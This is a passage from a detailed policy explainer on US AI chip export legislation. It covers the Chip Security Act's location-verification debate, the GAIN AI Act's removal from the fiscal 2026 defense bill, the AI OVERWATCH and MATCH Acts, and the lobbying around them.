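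In November 2026 Foster went further, telling MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Newsroom America. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and nobody else has confirmed his account.

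Foster's account is still plausible, because Nvidia had already said much of it in public. The action fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can indicate which country a chip is in. The Semiconductor Industry Association's "potentially infeasible" is hard to reconcile with this product from its largest member. The two are compatible only if the association meant something more demanding, such as a check that works even if the chip's owner tries to cheat. Neuffer didn't make that distinction, though it would have been reasonable.

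Supporters have exaggerated too. The action fund claims that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. At fibre speed, the chip would have to answer within 0.8 milliseconds, so a landmark server would have to be very close to the chip. GeoComply describes the chip's private key as "unextractable" and its signature as impossible to forge, a stronger claim than security researchers will make. GeoComply admits that network delays can make a chip look further away than it is.

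TechNet objects that some secure data centers have little or no internet connection. The action fund replies that such sites could use inspections, or certification by an American company that controls the chips. Certification answers the objection for American-owned sites. Foreign-owned sites would have only inspections, and the operators of a secure facility may not want to admit inspectors either.

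The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a more subtle objection, that location alone doesn't show who controls a chip. A server in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company that is training a model. The centre is right, and this limits what the bill can achieve. But knowing the location is still useful, because an official can at least go and ask whose chip it is.

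### Would a mandate make chips less secure?

Nvidia set out its position in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely. Nvidia argued that either one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who discovered how to use it could attack hospitals, air traffic systems and everything else that runs on Nvidia's chips. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

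Most of the argument in Nvidia's post is sound, but little of it applies to location verification. Signing a random number and returning it does not let anyone switch a chip off or read its data. The post does not discuss timed signals. Nvidia also accepts optional software that the user controls, which it distinguishes from a permanent flaw in the hardware.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has a stronger case because it addresses the bill itself. It makes three main points about security:

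- Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military systems are.
- The original bill would have Commerce study ways to modify chips that someone acquired illegally. The study could lead to a compulsory kill switch, and an attacker who gained control of it could shut down critical systems.
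- Old chips would keep their flaws after newer ones had improved, which would burden security teams that already struggle with outdated products.

The centre compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled phone calls but gave the government a way to unscramble them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw, and hardly anyone adopted the chip. Nvidia's post does not mention the bill, but it cites Clipper as a warning against built-in backdoors. The action fund rightly answers that, unlike a timed reply, Clipper needed new hardware, used secret algorithms and let the government read private messages.

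The flaw that the researcher, Matt Blaze, found let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it, whereas the centre says it allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. The equivalent failure for a location check would be a smuggler keeping a chip working in China while it passes the test in Malaysia. That would be bad for enforcement, but it wouldn't expose anyone else's chips.

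The action fund makes its own mistake about kill switches. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. The fund also says the bill bans backdoors and spyware, but the clause does not mention either.

The remaining security objection is that a mandate could make location software compulsory. Any program that can communicate with a chip's firmware gives attackers another target, as Fleet Intelligence already does, but a bank that distrusts Fleet Intelligence can decline to install it. Under a mandate, a bank in Frankfurt that bought exported chips might have to run the location software or let an inspector in, even if it had found a flaw in the software. The bill does not require open code or independent testing, which would reduce that risk.

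The fear of kill switches also has some basis in what the bill's supporters want. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned rules to stop chips from booting up without a proper licence. The bill he joined that month left this out, but in November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. A company could reasonably accept location checks and still worry that they would make Foster's next bill easier to pass.

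### Would foreign buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Mike Flynn of ITI makes the fullest commercial argument. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Friendly governments would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private. In his testimony, he adds that European officials are already weighing their dependence on foreign cloud services, partly because they fear an American kill switch.

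Flynn makes two concessions that weaken his argument. He accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, so he objects only to the government's role. He also calls the allies' worries about American technology "unfounded". His case is therefore that Congress should avoid a useful measure because foreigners would misunderstand it. That can still be right, since American companies lose customers even when the customers leave for a bad reason. ITI and other groups made a similar argument to congressional leaders in September 2026, saying that even the impression of more government control is harmful (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

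The best evidence for this view is that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume H20 sales to China. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator referred to American lawmakers' call for tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

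The regulator also said that unnamed American experts had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were "already mature", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, which was then in committee, had spent months telling Congress that Nvidia's chips were ready for location checks. Beijing could use the same claim as evidence that the chips were unsafe. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators suggested extending the inquiry to other American chips.

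The episode shows that even a proposal can cause Nvidia trouble in China, but it is much weaker evidence about Malaysia, Germany or Brazil. The checks are meant to keep chips out of China, and the Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, so it had reason to seize on the issue. It also objects to much more than tracking. When senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Neither ITI nor TechNet names a customer outside China that has refused American chips because of the bill.

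Buyers also can't switch to Chinese chips unless China has enough to export. The action fund says that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, when Chinese demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. As long as China cannot supply its own companies, it will have few good chips to spare for Malaysia. But the figures date from around 2025, and Chinese manufacturers have been trying to expand quickly. The danger that Flynn describes would grow as their production did.

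Supporters think a mandate would help American exports. The action fund argues that without a way to check on chips, BIS must either block sales to places with a smuggling problem or accept that some of the chips will go to China. Location checks would let BIS approve sales it would otherwise refuse. Kip Levin, GeoComply's chief executive, says the checks would also give honest buyers "a way to prove compliance".

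This argument became more persuasive in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia and four other countries. A Malaysian data center now has something to gain from showing where its chips are. However, the bill would mandate the check without requiring BIS to grant a licence in return. Congress would be hoping for faster approvals, but the Congressional Budget Office expects more refusals at first.

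TechNet adds a concern about sovereignty. Governments may see a remote check as giving Washington a view into computers on their territory, even if it reveals no user data, and respond by demanding locally controlled hardware. Their reaction could depend heavily on who runs the landmark servers. GeoComply suggests that trusted organizations could run them in friendly countries. A Malaysian regulator would probably object less to a server in Kuala Lumpur that it supervises than to one that reports directly to BIS.

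### Are the cost and loss of privacy reasonable?

Neuffer calls the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven", but gives no figure in his statement. The published estimates are low, though they come from researchers who favour location checks. The highest IAPS estimate for landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, that is $12.50 per chip per year, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

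The cost of false alarms is harder to predict. If 2% of those million chips failed a check each year, and each failure took $500 of staff time to resolve, the total would be $10 million, roughly as much as the servers. If 10% failed, it would be $50 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that even a rather unreliable system would cost much less than 1% of the value of the chips. A small reseller might still find it a serious burden to answer dozens of queries.

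The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also expects the mechanisms to need extra components and power, and to slow chips down. This would be a drawback for a feature that ran constantly or monitored workloads, but a timed reply is unlikely to have these effects because the chip would only have to sign a short message occasionally.

GeoComply offers a precedent from financial regulation. The Treasury office that enforces sanctions recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and American authorities have imposed billions of dollars in fines for serving them. So regulators already expect companies to know where some of their customers are. The comparison is limited, because a bank can check a customer's location at each login. Nvidia has no such regular contact with a chip it sold to a server builder two years ago, and the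 mandate would create that contact.

On privacy, the action fund argues that a chip's rough location reveals much less than the power use and temperature data that operators already record for every GPU, which could show when a company is training a model. The fund also says that companies would hold the data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Dorsey also stresses that a company would report possible diversions without handing over proprietary information.

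That description is too reassuring. An operator can monitor its own machines without sharing anything with outsiders, whereas the bill would let Commerce keep a central record of where each chip is and who uses it. The record would contain few personal details, but it would be useful to a rival cloud company. Flynn also objects that the bill raises the possibility of "workload verification", which would reveal what customers are computing. The action fund says the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". That is true of the basic check, but Flynn's objection is about the later study and what might follow from it.

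Opponents would rather spend money on BIS. ITI supports a proposal to raise the agency's budget by $215 million, or about 90%, and TechNet wants better intelligence and closer cooperation with allies. BIS needs the money, but more inspectors would still need to know which buildings to visit, and location checks would help identify them. Congress could do both, and the two would probably work better together than alone.

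### Should tracking lead to more sales or fewer?

Supporters of the bill want different things from it. The tracking companies promise "more expansive chip deals", and the action fund says American companies could export more. Others want to keep computing power away from China and treat tracking as one more barrier. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who testified at the same Senate hearing as Flynn, called computing power "the lifeblood of the AI economy" and stressed that China has less of it than the United States and its allies. When the administration let H20 sales resume in 2025, Moolenaar told the commerce secretary that banning them had been the right decision. Dorsey backs tracking but says American companies should not sell their most advanced technology to those who would use it against the United States.

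These positions are consistent as long as the extra chips go to allies. The action fund complains that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American companies. Some supporters, including Anthropic and Heritage Action, want to stop some exports as well as verify the rest. They also back the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress time to review sales of sensitive chips to adversaries.

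Licensed sales of the H200 to China may reduce smuggling by giving buyers a lawful source, but they also make it less obvious why anyone should track the same chip in Malaysia. GeoComply answers that many Chinese buyers, such as military users and state-owned companies, are still not allowed to have the H200, and that smugglers will concentrate on newer chips that remain banned. That justifies keeping the checks, but it would not satisfy someone like Moolenaar, who objected even to selling the weaker H20.

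Supporters also differ over how strict the checks should be. Dorsey praises the bill for letting companies choose a suitable method, and the action fund likes its flexibility for secure sites. Rehman thinks this flexibility could let a company comply through inspections it can anticipate.

Supporters of a mandate would probably disagree most about a data center in a country like Malaysia that passes every check and rents its chips to a Chinese company, within the limits BIS set in November 2026. Those who want more exports would see a lawful sale with proof that the chips had not been moved, while those who want China to have less computing power would think the policy had failed even though the tracking worked.

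## Autumn 2025: the GAIN AI Act is removed from the defense bill

In August 2025, supporters of the Chip Security Act tried to attach it to the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but failed. A different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, got much further. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it as part of its version of the NDAA in October, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text in December. The GAIN AI Act divided many of the same politicians and companies as the Chip Security Act, though it did not involve tracking chips.

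### An American right of first refusal

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren filed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The text, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere outside three groups of mostly friendly countries. Exporters also had to certify that American customers came first if they were selling to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to one that US intelligence believed hosted or planned to host an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. The Commerce Department had to refuse applications that lacked a required certification.

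Before it could certify this, the exporter had to:

1. publish a notice of the planned sale, including the price and quantity;
2. give American buyers at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms;
3. give those buyers preference over the foreign customer;
4. have no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and foresee neither a new backlog nor a loss of production capacity for American customers;
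5. give foreign customers no better prices or terms than American ones.

If Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20 chips to a Chinese cloud company and an American start-up asked for 1,000, the start-up would get them, and Nvidia could send the other 9,000 to China provided it met the remaining conditions. The first three steps would rarely stop a sale, because few American companies would want the H20 when they could buy better chips. The backlog test would be much harder to pass, because if Commerce decided that the H20 and a Blackwell chip were "comparable", an American company's unfilled order for Blackwells could block the whole shipment.

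The H20 fell just short of the act's processing performance thresholds, but the act also covered any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 has about 4,000. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticized the act for covering older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The act's nonbinding opening statement of policy went further and called for Commerce to deny licences for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's.

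The version that the Senate passed added a requirement that exporters certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home market, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Exporters would have found this very hard to promise. A Chinese cloud company, for example, could break the promise by renting computing power to a customer in Indonesia, and Nvidia might never find out.

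### The November revision

On 6 November Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its cosponsors were Warren, Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick, and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025). The revised bill dropped the promise about foreign competition and addressed several of the industry's complaints.

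| | Filed on 2 September | Introduced on 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that need a certification | To embargoed countries and some countries hosting their facilities | To companies located in embargoed countries, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there |
| Products | Any chip above the thresholds | Only products designed or marketed for data centers |
| Public notice | Must give the price and quantity | Need not reveal customers, prices or delivery schedules |
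| American buyers | Have at least 15 business days to make a request | Have the same period, then 15 business days to take material steps towards buying |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented orders that the seller cannot fill within "commercially standard" lead times |
| Exemption for American companies abroad | None | "Trusted" companies could skip some licences |

The revision gave Nvidia some protection against buyers who asked for chips only to obstruct a sale, although a shipment could now wait six weeks for an American purchase to go through. It also barred officials from choosing between competing American buyers.

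The exemption mattered most to cloud companies, which build data centers worldwide. A trusted company could send chips to any country outside the embargoed group without certain licences, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. It had to guard against diversion, undergo yearly audits or provide yearly attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. These conditions were the closest GAIN came to checking where chips were, and they resembled the company certifications in the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act.

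### Did American buyers face a shortage?

Warren said the measure would keep American customers, including small businesses and start-ups, from waiting behind Chinese technology giants. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie cited two signs of a shortage. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and Jensen Huang had recently told investors that "everything's sold out".

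Nvidia replied that there was no evidence that American buyers were unable to get high-end chips on time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Tom's Hardware called this "technically true", because Chinese buyers could get only the cut-down H20 while Americans could buy the full range.

Both sides could be right, since a chip promised in 12 months and delivered in 12 months is on time, but the customer has still waited a year. The case for the bill depends on whether American customers would have waited less if Nvidia had sold nothing to China. Selling H20s already in a warehouse would not have lengthened their wait. Making new ones would have done so only if they used factory capacity, memory or packaging that could have gone into chips for Americans. Huang's remark makes that plausible, but neither he nor the bill's supporters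 said how many extra chips Americans would have received.

The November definition of a backlog might have let Nvidia avoid the restrictions. If a year's wait was "commercially standard" for the best chips, an order due in 11 months would not have counted as backlog. Commerce would have written the guidance on such questions, so an administration that wanted to sell chips to China could have made the certification fairly easy to give.

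Some economists' objections would have applied even during a chip shortage. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the bill would speed up China's own AI efforts and prevent American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. A right of first refusal can lower prices because a foreign buyer has less reason to negotiate a deal that an American can take over. Brookings instead recommended more clean energy for data centers and policies to attract AI engineers, though neither would have shortened the queue for chips that autumn.

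### Nvidia against its largest customers

Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Amazon joined Microsoft in backing the bill in November, and Anthropic also supported it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Meta and Google had taken no position.

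Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers, and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese rivals in buying chips. They also liked the exemption for trusted companies, which could give them a competitive advantage, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). Their support is poor evidence of a shortage, since they would have gained from the exemption even if chips were plentiful.

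Nvidia called the bill unnecessary interference in the market. investingLive reported that the company had spent $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025 by mid-November, though that figure may include lobbying on other issues. It was far less than the billions of dollars Nvidia had earned from H20 sales to China.

The White House sided with Nvidia. In September its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration objected that the measure would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. President Trump had taken no position by mid-November, according to the Journal. On 20 November, Bloomberg reported that the White House was lobbying against the measure (Trivium China's *White House pushes back on chip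 legislation* (2025)).

The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* noted that some officials also doubted the law was needed, since Commerce already had the authority to control exports. Commerce did have that authority, but the bill's supporters worried that the administration would not use it.

### From the Senate's vote to the final text

The House passed its defense bill first, on 10 September, by 231 votes to 196, without the GAIN AI Act (Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025)). Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed a similar measure, but it never reached a floor vote under the restrictive debate rules set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-255*.

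Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put GAIN into his manager's amendment, a package of changes that leaders expect to be uncontroversial. The Senate passed the defense bill on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. Americans for Responsible Innovation celebrated this as a win for GAIN, and Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) led with the provision. But the Senate took no separate roll-call vote on GAIN, according to the voting record in LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025), so the 77 votes are weak evidence of how many senators would have fought for it.

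The two chambers' negotiators then had to decide whether to keep a provision that only the Senate had passed. On 3 December Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that GAIN had been left out of the defense bill. Huang was in Washington that day. He met Trump to argue against the measure, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*, and told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he had come to "answer questions about AI". But Bloomberg Law published its story before one o'clock that afternoon, so Nvidia's earlier lobbying probably mattered more than the visit.

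The negotiated text, which the Armed Services Committees released on 7 December (O'Connor, *What Does the FY26 NDAA Mean for Taiwan?*), did not include GAIN. The House passed the bill on 10 December and the Senate on 17 December (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). It became law that month.

### Who removed it, and why

Nvidia and the White House could only lobby the Armed Services Committee and party leaders who negotiated the text and could remove the provision. Wicker had put GAIN in his own package, so the resistance more likely came from House negotiators or party leaders. This is an inference, because the negotiations were private.

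The negotiators' reasons are also unclear. Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Transport Topics' fuller version of Bloomberg's story, *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, quotes a negotiator explaining the decision. Bloomberg described the decision as a lobbying victory for Nvidia and said the White House had lobbied against the provision too. The Business Times gave the same account a year later.

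White House opposition is the most likely reason GAIN was removed. GAIN's absence from the House bill does not explain the removal by itself. The FIGHT China Act, which would limit American investment in Chinese technology, had also passed only in the Senate's version, but the final law included investment limits of that kind. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, called these limits perhaps the law's most significant measure for separating the two countries' technology industries. Negotiators were evidently willing to accept a tough China provision from the Senate, so something about GAIN in particular must have put them off.

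The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the Defense Department's use of AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but no limit on selling China the chips used to build such systems.

### The Chip Security Act's failed amendment

Representative Bill Huizenga's attempt to add the Chip Security Act to the same defense bill attracted much less attention. His amendment, dated 29 August, was based on the softened July draft.

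It left out two of the original bill's most contentious requirements, that Commerce study ways to verify what a chip was computing and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. If Commerce found useful improvements to the security mechanisms, it would have to develop incentives for chipmakers to adopt them, such as faster licensing. But another clause still required Commerce to mandate those improvements within two years, so the incentives would have mattered only to companies that adopted the improvements early.

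The U.S. House of Representatives posted the amendment as an unfinished discussion draft, with question marks in place of the deadline for one assessment. The clause on the government's central record of chips contained a note asking which record was meant.

The House passed its defense bill 12 days later without the amendment. The Senate's version apparently did not include the Chip Security Act either, since LegiScan's list of the bills folded into it names GAIN and the FIGHT China Act but not the Chip Security Act. The December negotiators therefore had no tracking provision to remove, and there is no sign that they considered adding one. The Chip Security Act went back to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved a rewritten version the following March.

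### The H200 decision

The White House was considering H200 sales to China while negotiators were deciding what to do about GAIN, according to Transport Topics. On 8 December, the day after the final text came out, Trump announced that he would allow the sales. The House and Senate still had to vote on the defense bill, but by then neither could easily change it.

GAIN would not necessarily have stopped these sales. Its provision on denying licences for chips as powerful as the H200 was only advisory, and Nvidia could have sold them if it had met the conditions for certification. But the law would have required Commerce to refuse every application that did not meet those conditions.

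The administration then adopted part of GAIN's approach by regulation. Since January 2026, BIS has required a certification about American orders and factory capacity for H200 sales, which is very close to GAIN's backlog test. BIS also added protections that GAIN lacked, such as independent testing and a cap on shipments. But it did not require exporters to offer the chips to Americans first or to match the prices and terms, and it can drop its conditions without Congress's approval.

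GAIN also would not have satisfied anyone who objected to selling the H200 at all, since a chipmaker with no American backlog could have sold as many as it liked. On 4 December, a day after reports of GAIN's removal and four days before Trump's announcement, senators introduced a stricter bill, the SAFE Chips Act. It would make Commerce deny licences for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those already licensed for China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2025). The H200 was not yet licensed for China, so the bill would have blocked the sales if Congress had passed it in time.

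The push to limit the president's discretion began before the H200 decision, but the decision gave supporters of stricter bills a concrete example, because the administration had now approved a chip much more powerful than the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act took another approach and would require Commerce to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before approving a licence (Congress Docket). Banks became its Senate sponsor and had got it into the next Senate defense bill by July 2026, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). He now presented his bill as a way to write Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips into law.

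## January to July 2026: companion bills and the House defense bill

A location check can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China, but it can't stop Washington from licensing a sale to China, a Chinese factory from making its own AI chips, or a Chinese company from renting American chips abroad. Lawmakers wrote separate bills to address each of these gaps, and several smaller bills to help catch smugglers. In July 2026, senators moved to add two of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, to the fiscal 2027 defense bill together with the Chip Security Act.

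The table shows where the related bills stood in August 2026.

| Bill | What it deals with | Who would have to act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of advanced chips to China and a few other countries | Commerce would refuse some licences and notify Congress before granting others | House committee approved it, 42–2; a different version was going into the Senate defense bill |
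| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines, their parts and their maintenance | Commerce and State would negotiate with allies, then impose controls if talks failed | House committee approved it, 36–8; also going into the Senate defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Chips rented over the internet | Commerce could require licences | Passed the House |
| Cloud Security Act | Suspicious cloud customers | Nobody; cloud companies could choose to report | Introduced in the House |
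| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards for whistleblowers | Commerce would pay for useful tips | Introduced in the Senate |
| China AI Power Report Act | Information on China's AI industry | Commerce and State would report yearly | House committee approved its version, 47–0 |
| Longer limitation period | Time allowed for bringing export cases | Nobody; prosecutors and officials would gain five years | Introduced in both chambers |
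| ADVERSARIES Act | American affiliates of blacklisted companies | BIS would carry out a review | Introduced in both chambers |
| BIS STRENGTH Act | Shortage of specialists at BIS | Nobody; BIS could hire more easily | Introduced in both chambers |

### AI OVERWATCH: which chips Washington may sell to China

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025) lists six original cosponsors, all Republicans, including Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar. The first draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200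 Approval* (2025).

By the time the committee voted on 21 January 2026, the bill divided chips into two groups (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). "Restricted" chips are those more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models. Commerce would have to refuse every application to sell them to a country of concern and could not grant waivers. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, plus any other country under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state designates.

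"Covered" chips include the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X. Commerce could still license them, but it would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving a sale, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

A further rule is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip that falls just under a limit, as it did with the H20. If a chip first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and is powerful enough to count as covered, Commerce would have to treat it as restricted. As a result, Commerce could approve the H200 after a month's wait but would have to refuse a slightly weaker new chip.

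The month's wait gives Congress limited power to stop a sale. Suppose Commerce notifies the committees on 1 March that it intends to license 50,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company. If Congress does nothing, Commerce can issue the licence on 31 March. A president who wants the sale will presumably veto any resolution against it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

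Mast's bill borrows this procedure from the law on arms sales, under which Congress has reviewed large deals since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since then, and none has ultimately blocked one. Khawam argues that the formal review still has value because it makes sales public and prompts quieter bargaining beforehand. The State Department usually shows a planned arms sale to the committees 20 to 40 days before it sends formal notice, and it generally delays the notice if a chair or senior minority member objects. That practice is a custom, however, and Commerce might not adopt it for chips.

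The other parts of the January version would have had more immediate effects. They would have cancelled every existing licence to sell covered chips to countries of concern, then frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping ahead of China. The administration could have shortened the freeze by writing the plan quickly, but the performance limits would have stayed fixed for at least 24 months after that, covering most of the rest of Trump's term.

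The bill also offered American cloud companies an exemption from some licences, much like the one for "trusted" companies in the revised GAIN AI Act. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* for combining oversight of exports to adversaries with faster exports to allies.

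### The fight over presidential power

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The White House was much less supportive. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, wrote "Correct" when he shared a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority.

Some critics argued that the bill would unconstitutionally intrude on the president's power over foreign affairs. Khawam rightly points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports because Congress has delegated that power to them. Courts have never struck down the arms sales procedure, under which both chambers must pass a resolution and send it to the president. Congress has also imposed stricter rules directly, as it did in the fiscal 1999 defense bill, which moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's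 control to the State Department's because Congress feared that technology was reaching China.

Sacks made a stronger objection to the policy, arguing that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips, because strict controls hand customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. But Beijing does not intend to stay dependent on American chips, which weakens his argument. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told Chinese state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". In the meantime, the Commerce Department's January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

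Over two days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, several of which presented it as a Democratic plan. Two posts shared a typing error, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. It did not identify who, if anyone, had paid for these posts. Mast publicly blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions". Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars and its chief executive opposed the bill, but neither fact proves that the company was behind the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

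### The Senate's version of AI OVERWATCH

Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had sponsored GAIN, took up AI OVERWATCH in the Senate with significant changes. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- It would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months.
- Before licensing less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or divert factory capacity, break the rules on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorized parties gain remote access.
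- Commerce would have to license sales to countries of concern individually and could not give blanket approvals.
- Commerce would still have to write the Victory Strategy.

Banks's list includes neither a 30-day wait nor a resolution to block a sale. Commerce would judge sales that it approves itself, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s could probably make the required certification. The requirement would still change who is accountable, because officials would have to make a promise to Congress about American supply, similar to the one exporters make to BIS under the January rule.

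The ban on the best chips would matter more. Blackwell chips were already off limits to China, but the ban would prevent the president from lifting that restriction alone for 18 months. Trump has suggested that Blackwell sales might be possible in two to three years, so the ban could expire around the time he had in mind. Its time limit and Banks's description of it as support for "President Trump's policy" presumably made the bill easier for Republicans to accept.

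### MATCH: the machines that make chips

Tracking American chips would matter less if China could make enough good chips itself. Huawei's output has been small compared with Chinese demand, partly because the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would tighten those restrictions. It would also delay Chinese sales of surplus chips to foreign buyers who dislike American tracking.

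Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. He had ten original cosponsors, five from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim led the Senate version, according to the Office of Rep. John Mannion.

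The main gap is between American and allied rules. If the US government forbids an American company to sell a machine to a Chinese factory, the factory may be able to buy a similar one from the Netherlands or Japan. The most important of these machines is the deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon by shining ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Dutch company ASML makes most DUV immersion machines.

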